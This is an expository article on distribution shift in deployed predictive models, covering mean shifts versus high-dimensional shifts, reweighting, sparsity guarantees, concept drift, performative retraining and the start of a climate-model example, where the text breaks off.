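# Mean shifts and high-dimensional unpredictable shifts in deployed predictive models

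## Distribution shift, mean shift and retraining: the basic ideas

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records, that uses measured quantities, called features, to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. Features might include temperature, heart rate or the number of orders a customer has placed. The outcome may be a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, or a yes-or-no event, such as whether a patient dies in hospital. Once an organisation deploys the model, relying on its estimates in daily work, the incoming data start to differ from the records used to fit it. Statisticians call any such difference a distribution shift. Some shifts are little more than a change in an average, and refitting the model on suitable data usually corrects for them. Others affect many features at once in ways that nobody foresaw, and refitting often fails to correct for these.

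For example, suppose a town uses 100 megawatts on every day up to 22 °C, and each further degree adds 2 megawatts as air conditioners switch on. An engineer fits a model to records from cool years in which no day passed 22 °C, so the model predicts 100 megawatts at every temperature. On a 30 °C day, the town uses 100 + 8 × 2 = 116 megawatts, and the forecast is 16 megawatts too low.

The engineer then obtains records from a hotter region and refits the model on both sets. If demand there follows the same curve, the new fit has its bend at 22 °C and the right slope above it, and the forecast for 30 °C is 116 megawatts. But more homes in the hotter region might have air conditioning, so that demand there climbs by 4% per degree. The new forecast would then be 132 megawatts, which is 16 megawatts too high. The old forecast was too low by the same amount.

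Retraining of this kind works under two conditions. The added records must cover the new range, and the relation between temperature and demand must be the same where the records come from as where the model is used. Coverage is usually called overlap, which means that inputs that occur in use also occurred with reasonable frequency in training. In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture for a course on machine learning in healthcare, Kellis combines the two conditions in a theorem. If every input possible in use was also possible in training, and the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way, then with unlimited training data a flexible enough method reaches the lowest error that any model could reach in the new setting. Without overlap, the task is in general impossible, even with infinite data. An engineer who knows about air conditioners can extend the curve by hand, but the cool-year records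 do not supply the slope. The theorem's assumption of unlimited data matters because the number of records needed for coverage grows steeply with the number of features that move independently.

### Why ordinary training gives no warning

Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, describe the standard way to fit a model. From a family of candidate rules $f$, one picks the rule with the smallest average error on the training records:

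$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f(x_i))^2$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of record $i$, $y_i$ for its true outcome, $f(x_i)$ for the model's estimate and $n$ for the number of records. The average of the squared differences is the mean squared error. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. One error of 16 megawatts adds 256 to the sum, while sixteen errors of 1 megawatt add 16 in total.

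On the cool-year records, the flat line, a line that bends upward at 22 °C and a line that drops sharply there all have a mean squared error of zero. The error is calculated without any hot days, so nothing in the procedure favours the right curve. Testing on a randomly held-out part of the records also gives an error of zero, since neither part includes a hot day. Another ten cool years of records would not help, because, as Dockès and colleagues point out, more data from the same source do not correct a systematic bias in that source.

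For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged, even though the risks are then badly off.

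### What can change

Other things besides temperature can shift. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes drift over time, as patients and working habits change, from drift between settings, when a clinic takes over a model built elsewhere. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* lists changes in technology, policy, behaviour and demographics among the causes of drift. It gives the example of new diagnosis codes introduced during the coronavirus pandemic. Models built on the earlier codes lost accuracy from 2020 onwards because the frequencies of the codes and the relations between them had changed.

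A model can also cause the shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a lender whose model links Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts basing loans on footwear, all applicants wear Oxfords, but their creditworthiness doesn't improve. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* raises the same concern about hospitals, where a new algorithm may change the practice that generates its data.

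In a covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for a feature), the distribution of the features X changes, but the relation between X and the outcome Y stays the same. This happens when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is applied to cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat or a dog hasn't changed. The first hot summer in the town is another example.

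Where overlap holds and only the proportions differ, reweighting the training records can correct for the shift. If hot days made up 5% of the training records and make up 20% of days in use, each hot record can count four times in the average error. This requires no new outcomes, only a sample of the new inputs. If the training records include no hot days, the weight can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. Even with overlap, reweighting does not always help. Dockès and colleagues predicted smoking among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with training and test groups of different ages. Reweighting helped a simple linear model but harmed a flexible one. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship must fit some part of the range poorly, and the weights determine which part. A model that can follow the curve benefits less from the weights, and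 they make its fit noisier.

In label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes, while the features that go with each outcome do not. In January more people in a doctor's waiting room have flu, but flu still causes the same fever and cough. One can then correct the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule, without retraining. If one patient in ten had flu in the training records and four in ten have it now, the odds before any examination have gone from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six. A patient to whom the model assigns a 25% chance of flu, or odds of 1:3, now has odds of 2:1, or about a 67% chance. The AUROC would not reveal the problem, because patients with flu have the same features as before, and so do patients without it.

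Relation shift, also called concept shift or Y|X shift ("Y given X"), is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. For example, people in different parts of the United States use different names for the same soft drink. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which every cat is suddenly called a dog and every dog a cat. The pictures stay the same, so no number of unlabelled pictures could reveal the swap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks relation shift as the hardest kind for any learned model because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation.

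Relation shift is also common. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, examined 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, such as business or census records). Relation shifts were the most prevalent kind, although research has concentrated on covariate shift. Eight datasets are a narrow base for a claim about tables in general, but there is a plausible mechanism. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), images mostly undergo covariate shifts because people label them consistently, while tables undergo relation shifts because they lack some relevant variables.

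The air conditioner example fits that account. The engineer's model includes temperature but not the share of homes with air conditioning, so two regions with different shares have different demand curves. Adding the share as a feature turns much of the relation shift into a covariate shift, which training on a wider range of data can fix.

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different kinds of shift occur together more often than not, and a case from online retail is consistent with this. In *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a model at a large American online retailer that predicted churn from 368 features. A new customer counted as churned if they made no further purchase within a year. The retailer had never offered more than 20% off until it ran a "buy one, get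 two free" promotion, and the customers who came afterwards differed from earlier ones in their features. The relation between features and churn seems to have changed too. Large discounts offered by email were associated with more churn before the promotion and less after it. This reversal was found by comparing models fitted separately to each period, so it may partly reflect the new mix of customers. The loss of accuracy is clearer, as a neural network's AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.676, a drop of 7%, or nearly a quarter of its margin over random guessing.

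### How many directions, known to whom

A mean shift is a change in the average of one or a few features, with the rest of the distribution roughly unchanged. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, write the general form as $T(x) = x + \delta$, where every record $x$ moves by the same vector $\delta$, which has one entry per feature. They also define a version in which at most $k$ features move. Shifts differ in three separate ways: how many independent directions the data move in, whether anyone knows those directions beforehand, and whether the relation between the features and the outcome changes. Placing mean shifts and "high-dimensional" shifts at opposite ends of a single scale merges these differences.

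A shift can change many features while moving the data in only a few directions. Suppose a model takes in temperature readings from a hundred weather stations. In a heat wave all hundred readings rise, but the strength of the heat wave alone may determine how far each one rises. The shift would then be low-dimensional, and records from a few heat waves of different strengths would cover it. For images, where the raw features are pixels, Kulinski and Inouye propose translating the data into a space with a few meaningful dimensions and describing the shift there, which comes closer to counting causes than counting changed pixels does.

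Comparing only the means can also mislead in the opposite way, by missing a shift. A town where every day is 20 °C has the same mean temperature as a town where half the days are 10 °C and half are 30 °C. With the demand curve above, the first town uses 100 megawatts on average and the second uses 108.

Engineers who know in advance how the features will shift can work out which data to collect. If they expect hotter summers, they can look for records of hot days before the heat comes, much as climate modellers simulate a warmer world to train on. They can't target data collection this way when nobody knows which of several hundred features will shift, or in what combination.

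The number of features that shift doesn't determine whether their relation to the outcome changes. A new camera may alter thousands of pixel values without changing which animal each image shows. A hot summer shifts one feature, temperature, but may lead people to buy air conditioners, which changes how demand depends on temperature.

In a high-dimensional unpredictable shift, which is the hard case, many features, or their relations to the outcome, change at once in directions not known beforehand. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) model one such shift statistically in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*. They divide all possible records into many small cells, multiply each cell's probability by its own random positive factor, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The result is a dense random shift, made up of many small changes across the whole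 distribution. They contrast it with "sparse" shifts, which may be large but leave part of the system intact. Covariate shift, for example, leaves the relation between features and outcome intact. Their motivating example is the replication study, where a second team follows the same protocol but still introduces many small, unintended differences.

Such a shift changes the relation between inputs and outcomes as well as the distribution of inputs. Within any group of similar inputs, the average outcome moves at random, typically by more where outcomes are noisy or the group is rare. This undermines two standard remedies. One is to reweight individual records, but the weights can become unstable, or undefined where the training and deployment data do not overlap. The other is to use invariance methods, which look for a relation that holds equally in all the training data sources, but there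 may be none.

### Wider data and recent data

"Retraining" can refer to two operations with different requirements. Retraining on wider data means fitting the model again on data from other places, periods or simulations that cover a larger range of conditions. Retraining on recent data means fitting it again on the newest labelled data (records whose true outcomes are known), whatever range they cover.

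With wider data, the work can be done before the shift. It requires access to other environments, meaning sources of data with their own distributions, such as another hospital or another decade. Those sources must have the same features and known outcomes, and the relation between features and outcomes must carry over. Labeling the data can take a lot of expert work. Ong and colleagues wanted to use a model that traces the blood vessels behind the retina, but it had been built on scans of healthy eyes and did badly on eyes with macular degeneration. To fix it, experts had to mark up scans of diseased eyes by hand. Any such update also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new version performs worse on the old cases, so the team also has to test it on healthy eyes again.

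Retraining on recent data requires no access to anyone else's records and can correct for a relation shift, provided that the new relation lasts. If the town's households buy more air conditioners and demand now rises by 3 megawatts per degree, a model trained on records from a region with the old slope will forecast 8 megawatts too little at 30 °C. Retraining on the town's own records from this summer corrects the error. But recent data may cover only a narrow range of temperatures. After another cool year, the newest records still contain no hot days, and an engineer who retrains on them gets the flat line back. When the relation changes slowly, *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends updating the existing model with a few training steps instead of training from scratch. Repeating this each time new outcomes become known is called online adaptation.

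Recent data can be used for training only once the outcomes are known. The engineer knows each day's demand by the next morning, but the retailer had to wait a year to learn whether a customer had churned. In the account by Duan and colleagues, the company built its model in September 2013, when the newest customers with known outcomes had made their first purchase in September 2012. The promotion began in October 2012, so every customer it had brought in was still unlabelled, and the first of those outcomes became known only as the model went into use. Older records could not replace the missing data, because the company had never run a promotion of that kind before.

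## One shifting feature against two hundred: a worked example

A straight-line model is a convenient place to compare one shifting feature with two hundred, because one can write down every part of its error. Suppose the outcome is

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_p x_p + \varepsilon$$

Here $p$ is the number of features, the coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in the outcome when feature $j$ rises by one unit, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. In the training records, the features are independent, and feature $j$ has mean zero and variance $v_j$. An engineer estimates the coefficients by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the mean squared error on $n$ records.

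Each estimated coefficient has a random error with variance of about $\sigma^2/(n v_j)$. The variance is larger when $v_j$ is small because a feature that hardly moved during training gives little evidence about its effect. If every day in the records had a temperature between 19.9 and 20.1 °C, the noise in electricity demand would be much larger than the effect of those small temperature differences.

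In use, the mean of feature $j$ moves from zero to $\delta_j$ and nothing else changes. The error that feature $j$ brings into the forecast is the error in its coefficient times its value, and the average squared value is now $v_j + \delta_j^2$. Summed over the features, the expected squared error beyond the noise is

$$\sum_j \frac{\sigma^2}{n v_j}\,(v_j + \delta_j^2) \;=\; \frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n} \;+\; \sum_j \frac{\delta_j^2\,\sigma^2}{n\,v_j}$$

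The first term is the error from estimating $p$ coefficients, which is present even without a shift. The second is the error that the mean shifts add.

Let $\sigma^2 = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$, $v_j = 0.01$ and $\delta_j = 2$. One shifted feature adds 4/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.04 to the mean squared error, which is hard to notice beside noise of 1. Two hundred such features add 8, and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) rises from about 1 to about 3. These figures are approximate. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives the exact result for normally distributed features, which has $n - p - 1$ in place of $n$. With two hundred features, the total beyond the noise is then 8.18 instead of 8.02.

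The number of features affects the second term only through the sum, so a single feature that moved by 28 units would also add 8. The size of the term depends on how far each feature moves relative to its spread in training. Here a move of 2 is twenty standard deviations, comparable to a first hot summer after years of identical mild days. If all two hundred features moved by just one standard deviation, they would add 0.02 in total. A linear model with the right form can therefore tolerate many modest mean shifts.

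More varied data can fix the large errors. If the engineer finds records in which one feature has a variance of 4 instead of 0.01, that feature's share of the error falls from 0.04 to 0.0001. The same would work for all two hundred features without two hundred times as many records, since each record can vary every feature at once. Ten thousand records with a variance of 4 in every feature reduce the error from 8 to 0.02. But the engineer has to know which features to vary. Varying only a hundred of the two hundred leaves an error of about 4.

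In this setting, no method can beat ordinary fitting on the old records by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* for models whose form is right, meaning that some setting of the coefficients reproduces the true relation. Their error rate depends on the same ratio of spread in use to spread in training as the formula above. When the form is wrong, this guarantee no longer holds, and reweighting the records can work better.

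Very large models have the same weakness. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple neural network with many more parameters than training records. Such a network can fit the noise in its training data using a long tail of features with tiny variances. This does little harm while those features stay tiny, but a shift can make them large. In this analysis, as the number of training records grew, the avoidable error vanished on unshifted data but stayed constant on shifted data. Enlarging the network further, or averaging several independently trained networks, reduced the error on shifted data.

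### When features interact

The linear model needs so few records because it assumes that each feature has the same effect regardless of the other features' values. Suppose the engineer drops that assumption, divides each feature into ten bands, and averages the outcome in each cell of the resulting table. With one feature, the table has 10 cells, and 10,000 records put about 1,000 in each. With ten features, it has $10^{10}$ cells, so the same records reach at most one cell in a million. Widening the range of every feature no longer helps much, because the model needs records that cover the combinations of feature values.

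Most real problems fall between these extremes. If ten features act separately, each along a curve of any shape, a hundred averages are enough. If they also interact in pairs, the 45 pairs have 100 cells each, or 4,500 in total. With two hundred features, the pairs alone need about two million cells. An engineer who can rule out most interactions on physical grounds needs far less data.

Overlap is also harder to satisfy with more features, even when each feature overlaps well on its own. Suppose each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean shifts by 0.5. The best possible classifier for telling training records from deployment records would be wrong about 40% of the time with one such feature, but only about once in 5,000 records with two hundred independent ones. Nearly every deployment record is then a combination of values unlike those in training, although no individual value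 looks odd.

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) makes a general version of this argument for comparisons between treated and untreated people. The mathematics also applies to any other two groups, including training records and records in use. The paper assumes strict overlap, meaning that no combination of features makes it nearly certain which group a record belongs to, and shows that this limits the average difference between the groups' feature means. The limit gets tighter as the number of features grows. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), this means that not every feature can keep a sizeable difference in means.

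Adding the share of homes with air conditioning as a feature made it more plausible that two regions had the same demand relation. But each feature added for that reason also makes the regions easier to tell apart, which weakens the overlap that wider data depend on. The same textbook describes this tension.

### Reweighting the old records

Counting each hot record four times, as in the earlier example, is a form of importance weighting, which multiplies each record's squared error by

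$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability density of } x \text{ in use}}{\text{probability density of } x \text{ in training}}$$

The weighted average of the training errors then has the same expected value as the average error in use, provided the relation between features and outcome hasn't changed. The drawback is that a few records with large weights can dominate the average. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, measure this with the share of records that remain effective:

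$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the hot-day example, the other records each have a weight of about 0.84. With weighting, 10,000 records are about as informative as 6,800 ordinary ones (68%), which is a tolerable loss.

It gets much worse with many features. Take normally distributed features with variance 1, where feature $j$ moves by $\delta_j$. The weight is a product with one factor per feature, and for large samples the effective number of records approaches

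$$n \cdot \exp\!\Big(-\sum_j \delta_j^2\Big)$$

With a million records, a shift of 1 in a single feature reduces the effective sample to about 368,000 records. The same shift in ten features reduces it to 45, and in twenty features to 0.002. When the effective sample is smaller than one record, the data almost certainly contain nothing resembling most of the cases in use. The engineer might not notice this, because the formula for the share always gives an effective sample of at least one record when it is applied to the weights of an actual sample.

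This measure is stricter than necessary for some purposes. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that accurate weighted averages need a sample size of roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the shifts above, that is $\exp(\sum_j \delta_j^2/2)$, which has half the exponent. Twenty features then need about 22,000 records, and the requirement first passes a million at 28 features.

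The two estimates differ because the effective-sample formula squares the weights, which makes it depend heavily on rare, enormous ones, whereas Chatterjee and Diaconis average the weights' logarithms. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on estimating the probability of rare events, cautions that Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold is informative only if those logarithms cluster around their mean. With twenty features they cluster rather loosely, and allowing for one standard deviation raises the required sample size from 22,000 to nearly two million. Using this threshold therefore postpones the collapse by only a few features.

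So far the features have been independent. With correlated features, the sum of squares becomes

$$D = \delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the list of mean shifts and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of the features' variances and of how they move together. Suppose two weather stations have readings with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both means rise by 1, $D$ is 1.05, and about 349,000 of a million records remain effective. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, $D$ is 20, and the effective sample is 0.002, as bad as twenty independent features. Neighbouring stations hardly ever disagree that much in the training records.

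If the readings from a hundred stations have pairwise correlations of 0.9 and all rise by 1 in a heat wave, $D$ is only 1.11. The size and direction of the shift therefore matter, not the number of columns. Anchor regression, a method for data from several environments, is built around the directions in which those environments differ.

The same $D$ also appears in the linear model, where the shift adds $\sigma^2 D/n$ to the expected squared error. With noise variance 1, a million records and a $D$ of 20, the added error is 0.00002. If the relationship is linear, this error grows only in proportion to $D$, whereas weighting reduces the number of usable records exponentially in $D$. The linear model's added error is so small because the model extrapolates from ordinary temperatures to ones outside its training data. That extrapolation can be wrong, as it was for the flat line the engineer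 fitted to the cool years.

Maia Polo and Vicente proved that adding features can never raise the effective share in the limit of large samples, and they recommend selecting features before weighting. *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) similarly compresses the features into a few combinations. This raises the expected effective sample but introduces a bias. If the engineer drops the share of air-conditioned homes, the remaining features overlap better, but their relation to demand now differs between the two regions.

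### Rules that use only a few features

Sometimes most of the input features don't matter. A model that distinguishes cats from dogs doesn't need the colour of the top-left pixel, so a change in that colour should do no harm. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) turns this intuition into a theorem for yes-or-no outcomes.

Suppose that there are $n$ features, that the true rule $f$ uses at most $k$ of them, and that the learner considers only rules that also use at most $k$. The learner finds a rule $h$ that classifies all $m$ training records correctly. Let $A$ be the set of features that $f$ or $h$ uses, which has at most $2k$ members. If

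$$m \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d_k + k \log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

then, with probability at least $1 - \eta$, every such rule $h$ has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on any new data in which the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features may change in any way at all. $C$ is a fixed constant, which the theorem leaves unspecified. The quantity $d_k$ is the VC dimension of the rules on $k$ given features, a standard measure of flexibility: the largest number of records for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

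Both $f$ and $h$ use only features in $A$, so how often they disagree depends only on the distribution of those features. If that distribution is the same in both settings, the error rate is too, and a classical bound for unshifted data completes the proof.

The term $k \log n$ accounts for not knowing which features matter, and it is small. Suppose only three of two hundred features matter, and a table divides each of those three into ten bands. The table has 1,000 cells, so $d_k$ is 1,000, while $k \log n$ is about 16. Squaring the number of features to 40,000 only doubles the 16. A table covering all two hundred features would have $10^{200}$ cells.

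A learned rule can fail even when the true rule's features keep the same distribution, as Aaronson and colleagues show with a small counterexample. Suppose the outcome equals $x_1$, which is 0 or 1, and $x_2$ was 0 in every training record. The rule "$x_1$ XOR $x_2$", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, is then correct on every training record. If $x_2$ is always 1 in use, the rule is wrong on every record, even if the distribution of $x_1$ hasn't changed. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because it uses $x_2$, whose distribution has changed. A learner restricted to one feature could not have chosen this rule.

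An engineer can check part of the condition without new outcomes. The features in $h$ are known, so the engineer can use unlabelled records from deployment to test whether their joint distribution has shifted. The engineer can't check the features of $f$ this way, because the true rule is unknown.

Exact matching is a strong assumption, and a second version of the guarantee relaxes it. It assumes that every event involving the features in $A$ with probability at least $\epsilon$ in use was at least $r$ times as probable in training. The required number of records grows by a factor of about $1/r$. For hot days that went from 5% to 20%, $r$ is 1/4, so the engineer needs roughly four times as many records. If hot days never occurred in training, $r$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

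A third version covers rules that depend on a few combinations of features, such as the average over a hundred weather stations. Only the distribution of those combinations has to match. But searching through all possible combinations is harder, and the bounds that Aaronson and colleagues derive for a broad family of such rules grow in proportion to $n$ instead of its logarithm. When no rule is perfect, their bound includes the smallest combined error that any single rule achieves across training and use, so it becomes weak when the relation itself has shifted.

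To see whether sparsity matters in practice, Aaronson and colleagues trained models on Californian census records from 2024 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on records from Texas. The data had 711 columns, many of them yes-or-no indicators for a particular occupation or birthplace. A penalty on the coefficients controlled how many columns the model used. Accuracy in Texas, averaged over the two outcome classes, peaked at 86.8% with about 101 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 702. Accuracy on Californian records held out from training stayed near 87.6% throughout that range, so testing only in California would not have revealed the drop.

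The experiment is weaker evidence for sparsity than the two endpoints suggest. Accuracy in Texas was still 86.5% with 311 columns and 85.4% with 604. Most of the loss came at the end of the range, where the penalty was almost zero and the number of columns hardly changed. Large, poorly estimated coefficients on rare categories would explain that pattern at least as well as the column count does. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association, because they compared the columns one at a time and don't know which features the true rule uses.

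### When the coefficients move

So far, the relation between features and outcome has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that the features keep their distribution, each with an average squared value of 1, but every coefficient changes between training and use by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each feature then adds $0.2^2 \times 1 = 0.04$ to the expected squared error, and two hundred features add 8. These totals are the same as for the mean shifts, but data affects them differently. The table leaves out ordinary estimation error.

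| Situation | One feature | Two hundred features |
|---|---|---|
| Means move by 2, training variance 0.01, 10,000 records | 0.04 | 8 |
| The same, with 1,000,000 old records | 0.0004 | 0.08 |
| The same, with 10,000 records of variance 4 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Coefficients drift by 0.2, 10,000 records | 0.04 | 8 |
| The same, with unlimited old records | 0.04 | 8 |

With unlimited old records, the engineer knows the old coefficients exactly, but they are now wrong, and only records from after the change can help correct them. The number needed depends on how many coefficients changed. Refitting all two hundred from scratch on $m$ new records leaves an error of about $200/(m - 201)$. If every coefficient has drifted, the old model has an error of 8. The refitted model beats it after about 226 new records, and after 1,000 its error is down to 0.25.

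If only one coefficient has drifted, the old model's total error is 0.06. When the engineer doesn't know which coefficient it was, a full refit needs about 3,500 new records to beat the old model, and refitting on only the first 1,000 would make the forecasts worse. An engineer who knows which one moved can re-estimate it alone with about thirty records.

Old data can also do harm. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) works out when this happens in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, and its influence fades as records accumulate. The paper uses the best penalty for unshifted data, so a badly chosen penalty can't explain the results.

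The result is easiest to follow by comparing no data with unlimited data, for independent features of equal variance. Write $\beta$ for the old coefficients, $\tilde\beta$ for the new ones and $\|\beta\|^2$ for the sum of the squared old ones. Without data, ridge regression predicts zero every time, and its error is $\|\tilde\beta\|^2$. With unlimited old data it learns $\beta$ exactly, and its error is $\|\beta - \tilde\beta\|^2$. Expanding the square shows that the old data help only if

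$$\frac{\beta \cdot \tilde\beta}{\|\beta\|^2} > \frac{1}{2}$$

where the numerator multiplies each old coefficient by its new value and adds up the products. Nguyen and colleagues showed that, with many features and many records, the error moves steadily from one extreme to the other. Below the threshold, every additional old record makes the expected result worse. The noise level has no effect on where the threshold lies.

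If all the coefficients shrink to 30% of their old values, predicting zero gives an error of $0.09\,\|\beta\|^2$, and the old model gives $0.49\,\|\beta\|^2$. If the coefficients are equal in size, the old model also does worse than predicting zero when slightly more than a quarter of them change sign. The random drift in the table is milder because its changes are unrelated to the old coefficients and tend to cancel in the sum, so the ratio stays near 1 as long as the old coefficients are not tiny. More old data would still help there, down to the floor of 8. The greater danger is that relations fade or reverse in many features together, as the link between emailed discounts and churn did for one feature at the online retailer.

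When features have unequal variances, the harm can depend on how much data there is. A model needs more records to learn the effects of low-variance features. If those effects change, the error first falls as records accumulate and then rises. If the effects of high-variance features change, the error can rise first and fall later.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the pattern appears outside their equations. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models, to solve 32-feature regression problems using worked examples in its input. Under a strong relation shift, more examples made its answers worse, in close agreement with the theory. In a second test, they trained simple classifiers on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, then scrambled the low-variance components of the test images so they no longer carried information about the label.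 When few components remained intact, classifiers trained on more images did worse. The experimenters designed the shifts in both tests, and the exact theory covers only linear models and one sudden change, so neither the tests nor the theory shows how often companies or hospitals cross the threshold.

### When the forecast moves the data

Retraining on recent data is less reliable when the forecast changes the data, as it did for the lender who judged applicants by their shoes. Suppose a shop forecasts how far next month's sales will exceed their usual level and orders stock to match. A fuller shop sells more, so a higher forecast raises sales and may also make them more erratic.

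Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, study a simple model of this situation. If the shop uses the forecast $\theta$, the outcome is

$$z = (\sigma_0 + \sigma\theta)\,z_0 + \mu_0 + \mu\theta$$

where $z_0$ is random with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $\mu$ is the amount by which the mean rises per unit of forecast, and $\sigma$ is now the corresponding rise in the spread (it is no longer the noise level of the earlier formulas). The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(z - \theta)^2$. Its expected value when the data respond to the forecast, which Kabra and Patel call the performative risk, is

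$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\sigma_0 + \sigma\theta)^2 + (\mu_0 + \mu\theta - \theta)^2\right]$$

The first square comes from the spread of the outcome and the second from the gap between its mean and the forecast.

When the shop retrains, it sets the new forecast to the average of the latest outcomes, $\mu_0 + \mu\theta$. The first case is a pure mean shift, with $\mu_0 = \sigma_0 = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0$. Starting from a forecast of 0, retraining gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. At 2 the forecast equals the mean it produces, and the risk is 0.5, the lowest possible. Kabra and Patel prove that this holds for any number of forecast quantities, provided that the means respond linearly and less than one for one.

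If the spread also responds, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the forecasts follow the same path to 2 because the retraining rule uses only the mean, but the risk simplifies to $1 + \theta^2/4$. Each retraining raises the risk, from 1 at a forecast of 0 to 1.25, 1.56 and 1.77 over the first three rounds, and it settles at 2, twice the lowest risk. This agrees with the paper's general formula, in which the excess risk equals the lowest risk times $\sigma^2/(1-\mu)^2$, a factor of 1 here.

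The optimal forecast is 0, but with that forecast sales are on average 1 above their usual level, so the forecast is too low on average. An analyst who looks at the latest data will see this bias and want to correct it. The analyst can't tell from the data that the correction will double the standard deviation of sales from 1 to 2, because every record comes from a month when the shop used the old forecast.

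Even under a pure mean shift, forecasts never quite settle when each round has a limited number of records, because the average contains noise that each new forecast passes on to the next round. For $p$ forecast quantities and $N$ records per round, Kabra and Patel find that the forecasts' expected squared distance from the point where they would otherwise settle approaches $p\,\sigma_0^2/\big(N(1-\mu^2)\big)$. With 1,000 records, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, that is 0.0013 for one quantity and 0.27 for two hundred. The fluctuation disappears if the samples gradually grow, or if a penalty ties each new forecast ever more closely to the last.

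A different penalty, on the size of the forecast, can correct for the changing spread. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and the other numbers as before, plain retraining again settles at 2, where the risk is 1.125. Adding $0.75 \times \theta^2/2$ to the loss makes it settle at 0.8, where the risk is 0.9, the minimum. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the optimum is zero, and no finite penalty reaches it. To calculate the right penalty, the shop has to know how its forecasts affect both the mean and the spread. Kabra and Patel acknowledge that this is rarely possible in practice without good estimates. The shop could get such estimates by deliberately varying its forecasts and recording the resulting sales.

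## Climate-model components trained in one climate and run in a warmer one

Climate modellers can run the deliberate experiment that the shop needed. They can warm a simulated ocean by any amount and record how the simulated atmosphere responds, which lets them test directly whether training on a wider range of data corrects the errors caused by a mean shift.

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns 50 to 100 kilometres wide and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Clouds carry heat and moisture upwards, reflect sunlight and produce rain, but some are only a few hundred metres across, too small for this grid. Modellers therefore add a parameterization, a component that estimates the combined effect of the clouds in a column from the column's average conditions, such as the temperature and humidity at each height. Conventional parameterizations are simplified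 physical formulas that modellers tune by hand, and their errors contribute to the large uncertainty about future warming. Cloud-resolving models, with grids of 4 kilometres or finer, do better but are too slow for long projections. However, a short run of one can supply training data for a neural network that replaces the formulas.

### Training in one climate or two

*Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, 2018) presents such a network for an aquaplanet, a simulated Earth with no land and, in this version, no seasons. The training data came from a global model with a small cloud-resolving model inside every column. The network takes 94 numbers describing a column: the temperature, humidity and north–south wind at 30 heights, the surface pressure, the incoming sunlight, and two measures of the heat and moisture rising from the sea.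 It returns 65 numbers, mainly the rates at which each layer warms and moistens. One year of simulation supplied about 140 million training examples.

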